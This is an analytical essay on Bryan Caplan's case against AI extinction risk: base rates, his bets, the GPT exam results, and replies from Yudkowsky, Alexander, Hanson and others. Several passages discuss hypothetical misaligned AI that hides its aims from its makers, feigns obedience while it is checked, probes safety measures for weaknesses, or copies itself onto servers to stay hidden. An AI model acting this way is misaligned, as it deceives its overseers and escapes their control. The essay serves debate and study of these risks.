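# Bryan Caplan's case against AI doom, his bets and the replies

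## Who is Bryan Caplan, and why does he distrust predictions of doom?

Bryan Caplan is an American economist at George Mason University who thinks it very unlikely that artificial intelligence will wipe out humanity. He wrote for the economics blog EconLog from 2005 to 2022 and has since run his own newsletter, Bet On It. His books include *The Myth of the Rational Voter*, *The Case Against Education* and *Open Borders*. The newsletter's opening post, *What's In the Name?*, explains that the name refers to his two decades of making public bets, which he values because a bet forces people to make vague claims definite. Some of his bets concern AI. In 2017 he bet that the world would not end before 2030, and in *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (2026) he announced a second bet on the same terms. He still scoffed at extinction by AI, although he granted that AI had advanced much faster than most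 people expected.

Caplan opposes the view, here called AI doom, that advanced AI will, or probably will, kill humanity or permanently disempower it. He calls people who believe this "doomers". In the usual version, artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to do the full range of human mental work, leads to superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human at nearly every mental task. Alignment means making an AI pursue what its makers or users intend. A misaligned AI, called "unfriendly" in older texts, pursues something else, and doomers fear that nobody could stop a misaligned superintelligence.

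Caplan's distrust of this view starts with base rates, not with the technology. A base rate is how often events of a given kind have happened in the past, used as the starting estimate for the next case. The set of past cases counted is called the reference class.

### The argument of "So Far"

Caplan made his general case in March 2016 in *So Far*, a short post about five social forces that have worked wonders up to now. Industrialization took mankind from the poverty of the farming age to modern plenty. Population growth sped up innovation by adding people who have ideas. Computers made life richer and much more entertaining. Nuclear physics gave cheap, clean energy, and Caplan doubts that even the bomb has increased deaths overall, since a conventional conquest of Japan would probably have killed more people than Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Immigration allowed hundreds of millions of migrants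 and their descendants to escape poverty, and Caplan sees no clear damage to the institutions of the countries that took them in.

Anyone with a morbid imagination can picture industrialization ending in environmental apocalypse or global totalitarianism, population growth in mass famine, nuclear physics in all-out war, and immigration in the ruin of rich countries' institutions. Computers could lead to an unfriendly AI, "the Terminator scenario", and Caplan says no more about AI here. He doesn't think being able to imagine such outcomes is a reason to act. People need probabilities, and he thinks most arrive at theirs by picking a few nightmares that suit their ideology and dismissing the others as silly.

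He recommends thinking like superforecasters, the unusually accurate forecasters whom the psychologist Philip Tetlock studied. The first step is to find the base rate, which is low for disasters. If humanity's fears had come true at all often, people would be extinct or back in the Stone Age, because nobody gets lucky "a million times in a row". The second step is to check how long the good record has lasted and give centuries of success heavy weight. The third is to check how long people have been predicting disaster from the same source. If critics have dreaded industry since 1750, their dread mostly reflects how nervous industry makes people. A sudden alarm would be more worrying if everyone had thought industry harmless until ten years ago.

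Caplan closes by challenging the "selectively morbid", who fear one of the five nightmare scenarios but not the other four, to explain what makes that one different. He offers readers who fear all five only a bet.

Caplan's test treats an old fear as a weak signal, but the age of the fear of AI depends on whose fear one dates. In Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026), Ben Landau-Taylor reviewed the history of popular predictions that technology would destroy civilization and found none during the Industrial Revolution. They took hold after the First World War, first about weapons in general and later about fallout, overpopulation, pollution, nuclear winter and global warming. The public loses interest in each predicted apocalypse when it hasn't arrived after twenty or thirty years. Stories of robot uprisings go back to the play *R.U.R.* in 1920, which would make AI doom an old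 fear. But wide public fear that AI will exterminate humanity dates only from ChatGPT in 2022, and if one uses that date, Caplan's test counts in favour of worry. Landau-Taylor is sceptical of AI doom, but he too thinks people should judge each prediction on its technical merits.

### How much a clean record proves

Caplan does no arithmetic in the post. Laplace's rule of succession, an eighteenth-century formula for estimating a chance from a run of past trials, gives an idea of what his argument can yield. Suppose that a disaster has the same unknown chance *p* of striking in every year, and that before looking at any evidence one treats all values of *p* between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After *n* years without a disaster, each value of *p* keeps weight in proportion to (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the small values come to dominate. Averaging over them, the chance that the next *m* years also pass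 quietly is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1). The chance of a first disaster in those years is therefore

*m* / (*n* + *m* + 1).

For the next ten years, *m* is 10, and everything depends on where one starts counting.

| Reference class | Clean record | Chance of a first disaster within ten years |
|---|---|---|
| The human species | 300,000 years | 0.003% |
| Industrial society | 200 years | 4.7% |
| The world since the nuclear bomb | 81 years | 10.9% |
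| The world since ChatGPT | 4 years | 66.7% |

All four rows describe the same planet in the same decade. The bottom one also shows a weakness in the rule. With no record, the rule would give a 91% chance of disaster within ten years, because it starts by treating yearly risks of 90% and 1% as equally plausible. Four quiet years all but rule out a yearly risk of 90%, but they leave risks of 10% or 20% quite plausible, and a risk of that size more likely than not brings disaster within a decade. So the 4.7% for industry mainly reflects how little two centuries can rule out, and isn't evidence that industry is dangerous.

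A reader who signed himself Koenfucius pointed out the problem within hours in the comments on Econlib, which hosted the original post. Nobody had the means to wipe out humanity ten generations ago, so the first 999,995 of Caplan's million escapes involved no luck. Under Laplace's rule, the chance of disaster in the next trial is about one in a million after a million trials without a disaster, but one in seven after only five.

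The base rate for extinction depends on which past events one counts. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, discussed this in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, a reply to Caplan's colleague Tyler Cowen. At the time, he put the chance of extinction through AI at 33%. There have been perhaps a hundred major inventions since agriculture and none of them killed humanity, which gives a base rate of about 0%. But about a dozen times a more intelligent species has succeeded an earlier one, from australopithecus to Homo habilis and onwards, and on Alexander's telling the successor wiped out its predecessor each time, which gives a base rate of about 100%. (Laplace's rule changes these to 1% and 93%.) Writers on the rationalist forum LessWrong call trading such comparisons "reference class tennis" and advise against it. Alexander argues that anyone who prefers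 one class has to justify the choice, which is as hard as answering the original question. His own example supports this, since neither class fits AI well. Australopithecus did not design Homo habilis, and no earlier invention could make plans.

Caplan answered in a 2023 interview with Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation in the effective altruist movement. He admitted that people can play "base rate ping pong", countering one base rate with another. People who predicted the end of humanity have "never been right", but the average death toll from new technologies that can serve as weapons is high. He argued that concluding no base rate is better than any other is nihilism, close to David Hume's doubt that experience can teach anything, and would discredit both the rationalist project and the methods of the superforecasters. He also offered his own reference class, domesticated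 animals, and said that people had turned wolves into dogs without breeding dogs that turn on their masters.

Wiblin did not defend the nihilism either. He suggested listing the five or ten best-matching classes and taking something like an average or a median. For AI, some classes would make doom improbable, while others would make it plausible enough to be worth a closer look. Caplan is surely right that some base rates are better than others, but in his answer he gave no reason for ranking failed prophecies above weapons.

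### Yudkowsky's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI theorist with whom Caplan made his 2017 bet, had tried to avoid the dispute over base rates altogether. He answered the challenge to the selectively morbid in a long reply that Caplan reprinted as *So Far: Unfriendly AI Edition*. In most of it, he discusses four claims about AI and asks Caplan which one is false. On base rates, he distinguishes surface generalizations, which are patterns in how things have turned out, from deep generalizations, which concern the underlying causes. He holds that the deep generalization takes precedence when the two conflict.

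Yudkowsky argues that if telescopes showed a giant asteroid on course for Earth, the laws of gravity would not change to preserve a trend of rising living standards. Writing in 2016, he still expected 2017 to come next, even though every year for centuries had had a lower number. People believe that carbon dioxide will push temperatures beyond anything their local thermometers have recorded, because the behaviour of the gas is a deeper regularity than the readings. He adds that human brains produced the whole good record Caplan relies on, and that statistics about one barrel of billiard balls need not hold for balls drawn from another.

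His answer on selective morbidity is that he has a causal model in which AGI by default destroys everything humans value, and he has no such model for the other four nightmares. He would have to learn something very surprising about immigration to expect it to end the world. He would also have to learn something new to expect AGI to turn out well, though he allows that this would not be extremely surprising.

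The form of the argument is sound, and Caplan's steps don't allow for it. But the comparison with an asteroid makes it seem more certain than it is. Astronomers trust the theory of gravity because they have used it to predict the paths of countless bodies. Yudkowsky's model of superhuman AI had no such record, because there was no superhuman AI to observe. He partly concedes this when he says that for many people the laws governing AGI will not feel so crisp, and should not. A deep generalization overrides a surface one only as far as there is reason to trust it. Whether AI is a new kind of thing or one more machine like those before it is again the question of which reference class to use.

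Yudkowsky also mentions "anthropics", the study of how the existence of an observer limits what the observer can find. Suppose civilization runs a one-in-ten risk of extinction every century on each of a thousand planets, and a one-in-ten-thousand risk on each of another thousand. After ten centuries, about 349 of the dangerous planets and 999 of the safe ones still have inhabitants, and historians on all of them find no extinction of their own civilization in the record. Caplan's remark that predictors of the end of humanity have never been right has the same problem, because no one would survive to record a correct prediction.

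Survival can still be evidence of safety. Someone who knew only that she lived on one of the surviving planets should bet that it was a safe one, since the odds would be 999 to 349 in favor. Philosophers disagree about whether people who know of only one inhabited planet can reason this way, and Yudkowsky himself treats the issue as a quibble.

He reasonably puts more weight on near misses, because they and smaller disasters leave witnesses. His example is Vasili Arkhipov, the Soviet naval officer who refused to agree to launch a nuclear torpedo during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. A history full of such episodes is a reason to raise one's estimate of the risk, even though the world survived each of them. But there have been no limited nuclear wars since 1945, which is some reason to lower the estimate, because most people would have survived a war that killed a tenth of humanity and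 could have recorded it.

This sort of evidence is harder to use with AI. Most dangerous technologies harm a few people before they harm many, so years of mild trouble are some reassurance. But on Yudkowsky's model, a misaligned AI gives no sign of its aims until it is nearly certain to win, so the years before a disaster would look much like years when none was coming. This makes the model hard to refute, and it also means that quiet years can't confirm it.

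### Alexander on failed alarms

Alexander later wrote two posts against treating failed alarms as evidence of safety. *Desperately Trying To Fathom The Coffeepocalypse Argument* (2024) responds to people who reason that AI will turn out fine because someone once feared coffee and coffee turned out fine. (The blogger algon33, in *the doomers were right*, attributes the comparison to the AI researcher Yann LeCun.) Alexander argues that one false alarm proves only that false alarms occur. Perhaps the coffee story is meant to remind the listener of many needless panics, but people have also taken real dangers too lightly, including tobacco, lead in gasoline and OxyContin. Anyone who appeals to the panics must show that they are more common than the underestimated dangers, and Alexander suspects that nobody has shown this and that it may be impossible. He finds the same flaw in an argument from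 his own side. The computer scientist Stuart Russell likes to recall that Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear chain reactions less than a day before Leo Szilard discovered how to produce one. The story shows that experts can be wrong, but it shows very little about AI.

Neither post names Caplan, and the coffee post applies only partly to his argument, because he relies on a rough survey of past fears rather than a single case. He reasons that since humanity has survived, nearly all fears of its ruin have been wrong. Alexander considers a similar argument, that doomsday prophecies have an abysmal record because the world never ends. He replies that many prophecies of mass death have come true, and names the Black Death, the Second World War and AIDS. That is a fair answer to anyone who thinks disasters in general are rare, but it doesn't change the record of predictions of extinction.

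The other post, *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*, from late 2024, makes a more fundamental argument. In its example, a doctor warns a patient that 100 mg of an experimental drug may not be safe. The patient takes it and is fine. The doctor repeats the warning at 250 mg and at 500 mg, and the patient is fine both times. The patient then decides that the doctor is a fraud, takes 1,000 mg and dies. Alexander argues that if something is bound to happen at an unknown point, a warning that it may happen now is not a failed prediction each time it doesn't happen.

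The more confident the doctor's warnings were, the more credit the doctor should lose. Alexander compares a theory in which each new type of weapon sent to Ukraine carries a 2% chance of a Russian nuclear strike with one in which the chance is zero. If the two theories start out equally likely, three new types of weapon without a strike lower the probability of the alarming theory only to 48.5%. If the chance in that theory were 90% each time, its probability would fall to about 0.1%.

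A reader of Astral Codex Ten gave the example of someone who is 99% sure that an event will happen within the next 1,000 days, with each day equally likely. One day without the event barely changes the odds. After 500 such days, the chance that it will happen by the deadline is still 98%, but after 990 it is about 50%. So the fact that an event hasn't happened yet counts heavily against a forecast only when the forecast has a date and the date is near. Landau-Taylor notes that Yudkowsky makes a point of not giving dates. Yudkowsky's bet with Caplan, which uses 2030, is about the closest he has come to giving one.

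This also undermines the use of Laplace's rule, which assumes that the risk is the same every year. Alexander thinks AI resembles the rising dose: the systems grow more powerful, so the safety of the last one is weak evidence about the next. He contrasts this with a pundit who predicts dictatorship before every election. Nothing makes the chance of dictatorship rise each time, and he agrees that a pundit who keeps giving high odds should lose her audience. One of his readers complained that some of his examples assume the point in dispute, and the complaint is reasonable in the case of AI doom. It is hard to doubt that AI will at some level become dangerous in the ways Alexander mentions, by hacking important systems or helping terrorists. But Caplan denies that any level of AI will cause extinction, and the drug analogy doesn't show that one will.

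### Where the base rate stops

Caplan is right to ask for a reason before anyone departs from the base rate. People have imagined the end of the world many times, and the ease of imagining it again doesn't make it more likely. But how strong the reason must be depends on the starting probability. Suppose the evidence for AI doom is twenty times likelier to appear if doom is coming than if it isn't. That evidence would raise a starting probability of 1%, roughly the figure for the hundred inventions, to 17%, but would raise one in a million only to 0.002%. Nearly all of the difference comes from the choice of reference class, and "So Far" contains no argument for that choice.

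Tetlock's superforecasters start from the base rate and then adjust it for the particulars of the case. Caplan considers how often disasters happen, how long things have gone well and how long people have worried, but he stops before the adjustment. This has misled him at least once. In *AI Bet!* he put the base rate for new technologies grossly overpromising and underdelivering at 95% or more, and doubted that AI would be the exception. Within months the grade an AI earned on his labor economics midterm rose from a D to an A, and he told Wiblin that he had changed his mind about what such systems could do. The claim that AI will cause extinction is far bigger than the claim that it can do well on an exam, and it needs far better evidence. But if the evidence is an account of how AI would come to kill people, as Yudkowsky's is, a low base rate is a reason to doubt the account and can't show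 where it goes wrong. Caplan has to dispute the mechanism itself to show that.

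## Does Caplan think a superintelligent AI could or would turn on us?

Yudkowsky explained the mechanism in four claims in his March 2016 reply, which Bet On It reprints. Caplan answered briefly the same month. He accepted Yudkowsky's view of the goals an AI might have, but he rejected the idea that AIs would quickly surpass people and didn't think the danger was a critical problem.

### The four claims

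The orthogonality thesis holds that intelligence can serve almost any goal, so a very clever AI need not be good. Yudkowsky adds that moral internalism, the view that anyone who fully grasps what is right will want to do it, is false. If it were true, a clever enough AI would work out morality and behave well. Caplan agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice". He found the rest too "jargony" to judge and assumed it all meant roughly the same thing. The claims are not quite equivalent, since one can deny that niceness is automatic and still think intelligence makes it likely, but his later arguments don't depend on the difference.

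Instrumental convergence is the claim that very different goals give an AI the same reasons to gather resources and avoid interference. Yudkowsky's example is a paperclip maximizer, an imaginary AI that cares only about making paperclips. It doesn't hate people, but they are made of atoms it could turn into paperclips. It would also have reason to improve itself, persuade its programmers that it was friendly, and hide its real thoughts from them. Caplan replied to this argument with one word, "Agree."

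Caplan disagreed with Yudkowsky about rapid capability gain, the claim that AIs might improve very fast, end up far more capable than people, or both. He said that the claim, taken literally, asserts only a possibility, and he wished Yudkowsky had given a probability with a time frame. He found neither scenario plausible, and said he would be grateful for self-driving cars by the time his younger son could drive, ten years later. In the comments, Yudkowsky conceded that only probabilities matter, but he refused to name a year because he thought nobody knew enough. If forced to answer, he said, he would infer a horizon of 8 to 40 years from his own plans. He also said he would be "pretty shocked" if life was still going on as usual two years after an AGI could pass for human in an hour of unrestricted questioning.

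Yudkowsky's last claim is that the other three together make misaligned AI a critical problem. Caplan thought "not automatically nice" a flimsy reason to worry, because no creature is automatically nice, least of all humanity. He argued that the conclusion needed a stronger premise, that AIs have a non-trivial chance of being dangerously un-nice. He did find that plausible, but only because many governments will build such AIs on purpose, and that prospect scared him no more than the un-nice governments that already exist. A larger role for AI even made him a little less worried, given how often human error and passion have mattered in nuclear politics. He had the same priorities years later, around 2022, when he told Gus, the host of the Utilitarian Podcast, that it was strange to spend mental effort on AI risk when nuclear missiles could already be in the air.

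Yudkowsky asked in the comments why Caplan was so calm. Did he think a paperclip maximizer would be harmless even if it was smarter than people? Did he think one about as smart as people would be harmless, and that none would get much smarter? Or did he think only a government would build anything so un-nice, and only on purpose? Caplan's post suggests he doubted that AIs would become much smarter than people, or that anyone but a government would make a dangerous one. By 2023 he was relying mostly on the second doubt.

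That is awkward for someone who accepts instrumental convergence. The paperclip maximizer is dangerous even though its makers wanted only paperclips. A reader called John pointed out that if Caplan agreed with this, dangerous AIs would be easy to make by accident, without a malevolent government. Another reader, roystgnr, had repaired software that corrupted files, hard drives and firmware. He said every repair began with some form of switching the machine off and restoring a backup, which is impossible for the universe.

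Caplan's position is consistent. Instrumental convergence describes what an AI would do if it pursued an open-ended goal without restraint, and he can accept this while denying that anyone will build such an AI. But his argument then depends on how easily engineers can avoid building one by mistake.

### Why avoiding it might be hard

Yudkowsky had given four reasons to expect difficulty, and Caplan's reply doesn't discuss them. Most of the work in launching a rocket goes into stopping it from exploding, because it has to withstand far more heat and acceleration than a bridge does. Yudkowsky argued that methods that control today's machine learning may similarly fail under the strain of superhuman intelligence. A probe to Neptune has to work the first time, because no test on Earth quite reproduces the voyage. Engineers can send it a software patch after launch, but only if its antenna still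 works, and they may likewise be unable to fix an AI whose mechanism for accepting corrections is faulty.

Yudkowsky relies most on a comparison with cryptography. A code has to withstand people who are looking for its weaknesses, and an AI that has gone wrong may search for weaknesses in the safety measures around it. If its makers block one kind of behavior, it may find another that is almost the same. He also complains about incentives, because developers can keep a robotic car from running people over without solving these larger problems. He saw AI developers taking less care over them than engineers take over an ordinary bridge.

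Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares made much the same case in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review of the book for Lawfare, Kraus (2025) objects that such analogies can mislead when a technology has no clear precedent. He also questions the clean break they assume between AIs too weak to be dangerous and the first one that could kill everyone. The comparison with a space probe depends on that break. If AIs improve by small steps, engineers can find each generation's faults while they are still survivable, and can use that generation to help align the next. How hard alignment is therefore depends a good deal on whether Caplan was right to side against Yudkowsky about how fast AI will improve.

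### Foom

Foom is the nickname for a very fast rise in an AI's abilities as it improves itself. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason and a friend of Caplan's, has argued with Yudkowsky about it since 2008. In 2016, Caplan declared Hanson the winner but offered no argument of his own.

Hanson restated his case in *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live*, a 2023 interview with the writer Richard Hanania. He argues that the world has grown fairly steadily, through countless innovations that each made a modest difference somewhere. Foom requires one obscure project to outgrow everything else before anyone can react, and its priorities to change radically as it grows, which he says has no precedent in history. Hanson regards any ordinary company as a kind of superintelligence, since it can do far more than one person and can improve itself, yet no company has taken over the world. Investors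 already put money wherever improvement is cheapest, so he asks where a sudden, enormous and overlooked opportunity would come from. He puts the chance that a fast takeoff ends the world below 1%.

Hanania objected that people improve their societies vastly faster than chimpanzees do, so a being far more intelligent than people might do so even faster. Hanson answered that intelligence already varies across the world and that investing in the smartest companies doesn't earn unusual returns. His answer is good for differences among people and companies, but it has little bearing on a gap as wide as the one between people and chimpanzees.

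Events since have mostly matched Hanson's expectations. AI has improved very quickly, but several companies have advanced side by side and none has left the rest of the world behind. Yudkowsky and Soares, however, are worried about later systems. Kraus reports that one of their reasons for expecting superintelligence is that companies could build AIs that automate AI research and so speed up the whole industry. A rapid takeoff would probably start that way.

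Hanson also agrees with Caplan less than Caplan's reply suggests. He expects artificial life to conquer the Earth eventually and to be unlike us, and denies only that this will happen suddenly. Caplan told Wiblin that he had recently assured Hanson that humans would never let machines replace them. Hanson had asked about a million years from now, and Caplan admitted that he had no idea.

### Does the argument need an infinite intelligence?

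Caplan gave an objection of his own in The Guardian's *This economist won every bet he made on the future* (2023). He said doomers believe that an AI able to raise its own intelligence would reach infinite intelligence "in an instant". He granted that nobody could stop an infinitely intelligent AI, but said this follows only from how doomers define it. He questioned why AI would be infinite when "nothing else has ever been infinite".

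This misdescribes Yudkowsky's view. The claim that Caplan rejected in 2016 was about "large absolute differences of capability", which are finite. In their book, Yudkowsky and Soares compare a war between humanity and a superintelligence to a cavalry regiment of 1825 facing a modern army. According to Kraus, they expect the superintelligence's advantage to come from thinking perhaps thousands of times faster than people, remembering more, copying itself in minutes and finding strategies that no human can anticipate. None of these abilities has to be unlimited.

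Self-improvement doesn't have to run to infinity either. Suppose that an AI's first improvement to itself makes possible a second one that is *r* times as large, which makes possible a third that is *r* times as large again, and so on. If *r* is less than 1, each step is smaller than the last and the total comes to

1 / (1 − *r*)

times the first improvement. With *r* at 0.5, the total is only twice the first step. At 0.9 it is ten times, and at 0.99 a hundred times. Returns diminish throughout and nothing becomes infinite, but the AI may still end up a long way ahead.

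It is harder to say how far ahead the AI would have to be, and Caplan's complaint about definitions has some merit here. In May 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel recalled being asked to define intelligence. He said it was the ability to achieve one's goals across many domains, and his questioner asked whether that made Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world. If intelligence means the ability to get one's way, then a superintelligence gets its way by definition, and we learn nothing about AI. If it means skill at reasoning, someone has to show how that skill would lead to control. A chess program has only finite skill, yet no human can beat it in an even game. If it started without its queen and both rooks, though, a grandmaster would win easily. An AI that began with no money, factories or allies would be in a position more like that of the handicapped program.

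Caplan comes closest to saying this in his interview with Wiblin. He agreed with Wiblin's summary of his view, that there is only so much one can do with intelligence, and added that no intelligence in the universe could find ten words that would make him kill himself. He also warned against treating AI as "the one ring to rule them all", the resource that brings all the others with it. The economic idea behind this is the production function, which relates inputs to output. Many inputs substitute poorly for one another. For example, doubling the number of workers doesn't make it possible to build a car with half the materials. Similarly, perfect instructions for a nuclear bomb would be of little use to someone who had only the materials in his hometown.

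However, he was talking about AI as an adviser to people who want to make a deadly germ. An AI acting for itself could try to acquire the missing materials. He never says outright that a superintelligence would be too weak to take over, and some of his other answers suggest otherwise. Wiblin asked whether, by 2035, AIs would be able to copy themselves onto servers around the world and stay hidden for months. Caplan thought so, if nothing else changed, but he expected defenses to improve too. If attackers kept the advantage for a decade, he thought starvation would probably follow, because society depends so heavily on computers. It wouldn't shock him if AIs could do the mental work of 10 billion people by 2060.

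Wiblin then raised an argument from Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. AIs could displace people without being smarter than them, because software can be copied in moments, while a person takes about twenty years to raise. Caplan replied that machines already outnumber him, but they don't worry him because people built them to do what people want. Here he is relying on the machines' motives and no longer on the limits of intelligence.

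### Obedient by design

Caplan told Wiblin there was a less than 1% chance that, by 2060, machines would exist that pursue their own goals as people do and whose owners can't simply edit those goals. He argued that people don't want to build such machines. He compared AI to the computer opponents in the strategy game Civilization II, which try to beat the player but whose preferences the player can change. He said there would also be a kill switch, since people hardly ever build a machine they can't turn off. If he somehow learned that AI would have neither safeguard, he would worry quite a bit more, though he still wouldn't lose sleep.

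Caplan gives his fullest account of why AIs will obey in *AGI Will Be Just Like Subservience Except*, a review from around spring 2025 of a thriller in which Alice, a household robot, starts killing people. He thinks the film gets the normal behavior of AGI right, because millions of other robots in it build skyscrapers and perform surgery without trouble. He argues that AGIs will serve their owners because nearly all customers want that and manufacturers will design them accordingly. AGIs may break down or cope badly with something new, but they won't acquire independent desires, and they won't murder anyone unless people design them to. He expects manufacturers to rule out even defensive violence for fear of bad publicity, and regulators to be as overcautious as ever. A robot whose owner told it to kill an enemy would refuse, and might call the police.

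Alice goes wrong for two trivial reasons. Her owner has her delete her memory of *Casablanca* so she can watch it as if for the first time, and his wife remarks that helping people sometimes means ignoring what they say they want. Caplan objects that if this were enough, robots would be going on rampages all the time. This is a good point about the film, but it works less well for real AIs, because a company sells millions of copies of one model, and any fault in that model is in every copy.

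At the end, Caplan predicts that his worried friends will say the real apocalypse will be subtler than the film's. He admits he has no new argument to calm them and repeats his offer to bet.

Yudkowsky and Soares would deny that anyone designs a modern AI in the sense Caplan needs, because such systems are "grown, not crafted". Kraus explains that engineers set up billions of numbers and let an algorithm adjust them over months of training, until the system performs well. The result may be 500 billion numbers that nobody can read like a program. A programmer wrote the preferences of an opponent in Civilization II into a file, but a large language model has no such file, so a company that dislikes what its model does has to train it further and check whether the behavior has changed. Yudkowsky and Soares add that training a system to succeed at difficult tasks also trains it to pursue goals,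 and not necessarily the intended ones, just as evolution selected people for survival and reproduction but they ended up craving ice cream.

Kraus answers that evolution had no engineers who could stop the process, run tests and make changes, and no companies that had to sell useful products and obey the law. This is close to Caplan's own argument, and it implies that market pressure helps shape what an AI becomes. But customers and testers can reward only the behavior they see, so they can't tell an AI that obeys because it wants to from one that obeys because it expects to be checked. Caplan ought to grant this, since he agreed in 2016 that a misaligned AI would have reason to hide its thoughts.

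Customers also want more than obedience. One reader of the film review compared buying AI to hiring managers, where a chief executive afraid of falling behind may pick a brilliant and headstrong candidate over a docile one, and may later lose the company to him. The reader thought AI companies knew how to make their models more capable but were much less sure how to make them more obedient. Wiblin had made a similar point, that companies and governments gain a competitive advantage by handing more decisions to AIs that act faster on their own. Caplan replied that "pseudo-autonomy", in which an AI acts freely but its owner can always overrule it, would bring almost all the same benefits. That may well be true when the owner has time to check the AI's decisions, but the benefits of speed come largely from skipping those checks.

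### How obedient AI has been

The AIs that companies have sold so far give Caplan some support. In December 2025, Kraus pointed out that the systems leading up to superintelligence have mostly been fairly harmless chat assistants, as one would expect from firms that have to please their customers. But he also noted that they have occasionally encouraged delusions or suicidal thoughts, and that they state falsehoods confidently.

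Caplan allows for AIs that break down or cope badly with something new, and he could fairly count these failures as examples. A chatbot that humors a deluded user is nothing like Alice. Still, the companies failed to eliminate this behavior even though they had every commercial reason to.

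## Does Caplan expect AI to change the world slowly, and has it?

Caplan has also doubted that AI would matter much any time soon. In January 2023, within two months of ChatGPT's release, he wrote in *AI Bet!* that at least 95% of new technologies grossly overpromise and underdeliver. Enthusiasm for AI looked to him like "mass hysteria", and he cited the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's maxim that people overrate the importance of whatever they are thinking about. He gave no source for the 95% figure, but he had just run a small experiment.

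### The midterm

Caplan's colleague Alex Tabarrok had assured him that existing AIs could beat most of their economics students. In December 2022 Caplan predicted that ChatGPT would earn a C-minus on one of his exams, the grade he normally gives students who repeat relevant slogans without understanding much. He then gave it his latest labor economics midterm and published every answer with his marks in *ChatGPT Takes My Midterm and Gets a D*.

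The exam had six true-or-false statements, each worth 2 points for the answer and 8 for the explanation, and two longer questions worth 20 points each. On Caplan's curve, 60 points out of 100 earned an A and 35 a C. ChatGPT scored 31, a D. It got no points for a question about licensing car mechanics. If licensing doesn't improve their work, it makes mechanics scarcer without reducing demand for them, so their wages rise. ChatGPT answered that wages wouldn't necessarily rise. Its versatility impressed Caplan most, since it would attempt almost any question, but he concluded that enthusiasts had been picking out its best work.

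The computer scientist Scott Aaronson compared Caplan's reaction to calling a chess-playing horse unimpressive because it won only three games out of ten. He said that for most of his life, an AI that could get a D on Caplan's midterm would have been science fiction. Matthew Barnett, then a researcher at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, recounts the exchange in *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A*. He made the related point that ten years earlier a computer usually couldn't have produced even a coherent answer. Caplan granted that the D was impressive "in some sense" but couldn't get excited about it. He was judging the program by its grade rather than by how fast the grades were rising, as his critics were.

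OpenAI released GPT-4 that March, and one of Caplan's readers, Collin Gray, gave it the same exam. Caplan admitted in *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A* that it scored 73, an A, which would have been the fourth-highest mark in the class. It scored 17 out of 20 on a long question about inflation and the minimum wage, on which ChatGPT had scored 6, but still got the car mechanics question wrong. Barnett ran the exam separately, tried to grade as strictly as Caplan, and gave it 66, also an A.

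Caplan graded the answers himself and knew which ones came from the AI. After the first test, he acknowledged that readers might suspect him of bias against it. If he was biased, GPT-4's A is more convincing. He was more worried that the new model had learned the answers from his blog post, although knowledgeable friends told him it had no newer training data.

To settle the matter, Caplan gave GPT-4 an exam from a course he had never taught before, so there were no earlier exams for it to learn from. It scored 74 out of 90, the highest mark in the class, where 50 was enough for an A. Caplan compared himself to the apostle Thomas, who wouldn't believe in the resurrection until he had touched the wounds. He published the results in *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A* on April 3, 2023.

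The new exam tested knowledge of Caplan's views as well as economics. Two of its six questions explicitly asked for his own explanation. GPT-4 also lost five points on universal basic income, partly for missing what Caplan considers the real purpose of an experiment with it, which is to convince supporters that they are misguided. One reader complained that he was docking points for disagreement. But the exam did rule out the possibility that GPT-4 had memorized the answer key, which is what Caplan had set out to test.

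### The bet with Barnett

After the D, Barnett had challenged Caplan to a bet. By January 30, 2029, Caplan must give his six most recent midterms to an AI of Barnett's choice, which may take each exam only once. If it gets an A or A-minus on at least five of them, Caplan owes Barnett $500. Otherwise, Barnett owes Caplan $500. Barnett paid his stake in advance. If he thinks an exam was flawed or graded unfairly, he can appeal to Tabarrok or another economist they both accept, who may replace the exam with an earlier one. More than four replacements would cancel the bet.

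Caplan later said that he wouldn't have been surprised by a C in 2023, a B three years on, and an even mix of A's and B's by 2029. If an AI has the same chance *p* of an A on each exam, and the results are independent, its chance of at least five A's in six is

*p*⁶ + 6*p*⁵(1 − *p*).

With *p* at 0.5 this comes to 11%, so at even stakes the bet looked very good for Caplan. After GPT-4's first A, he put his own chance of winning at 10 to 15%, "via luck", which corresponds to a *p* of about 0.9. The calculation is rough, because an AI that does well on one of his exams will probably do well on the others. Still, within three months his and Barnett's chances of winning had roughly reversed.

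Caplan didn't concede, partly because inflation was reducing the real value of what he would have to pay. That summer he wrote that Barnett "seems likely to beat me". Barnett has until 2029 to win, and models have improved so much since GPT-4 that Caplan's main remaining hope is that his own grading is unpredictable.

### What Caplan gave up and what he kept

After the first A, Caplan wrote, "Base rates have clearly failed me." He called GPT-4 the exception that proves the rule, so he gave up his forecast for this technology but kept his general rule that new technologies disappoint. A reader of *AI Bet!* had already pointed out that someone who always predicts disappointment will be right 95% of the time but will miss every technology that transforms the world until it is too obvious to ignore. A 95% base rate means starting at odds of 19 to 1 against a technology being transformative, and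 strong evidence can overcome those odds. Caplan had such evidence in January, when a program could attempt almost any question in plain English, but he gave more weight to its D.

Another reader joked that studies show little overlap between what AIs do in school and the skills they need on the job. This was a dig at *The Case Against Education*, in which Caplan argues that students learn little in school that they later use at work. The joke also applies to the part of his position that GPT-4 didn't refute. He had been wrong about what AI could do, but an A in labor economics doesn't show that AI will transform the economy.

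Caplan soon bet Barnett on that too. *Explosive Growth Bet* sets out the terms, which depend on gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. If it rises more than 30% above its previous peak in any single year before 2043, after adjusting for inflation, Caplan pays Barnett the value at that time of $2,000 of American stocks bought in July 2023. Otherwise Barnett pays him the value of $500 of the same stocks. They chose stocks because $2,000 in cash would be trivial in the world Barnett expects. Caplan added that he really hoped to lose.

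Barnett argues that AI workers could multiply much faster than people, because factories can keep making computers to run them. The new workers would also innovate and improve later AIs. Growth could then accelerate until it reached physical limits, and he thinks it might be extremely high by then.

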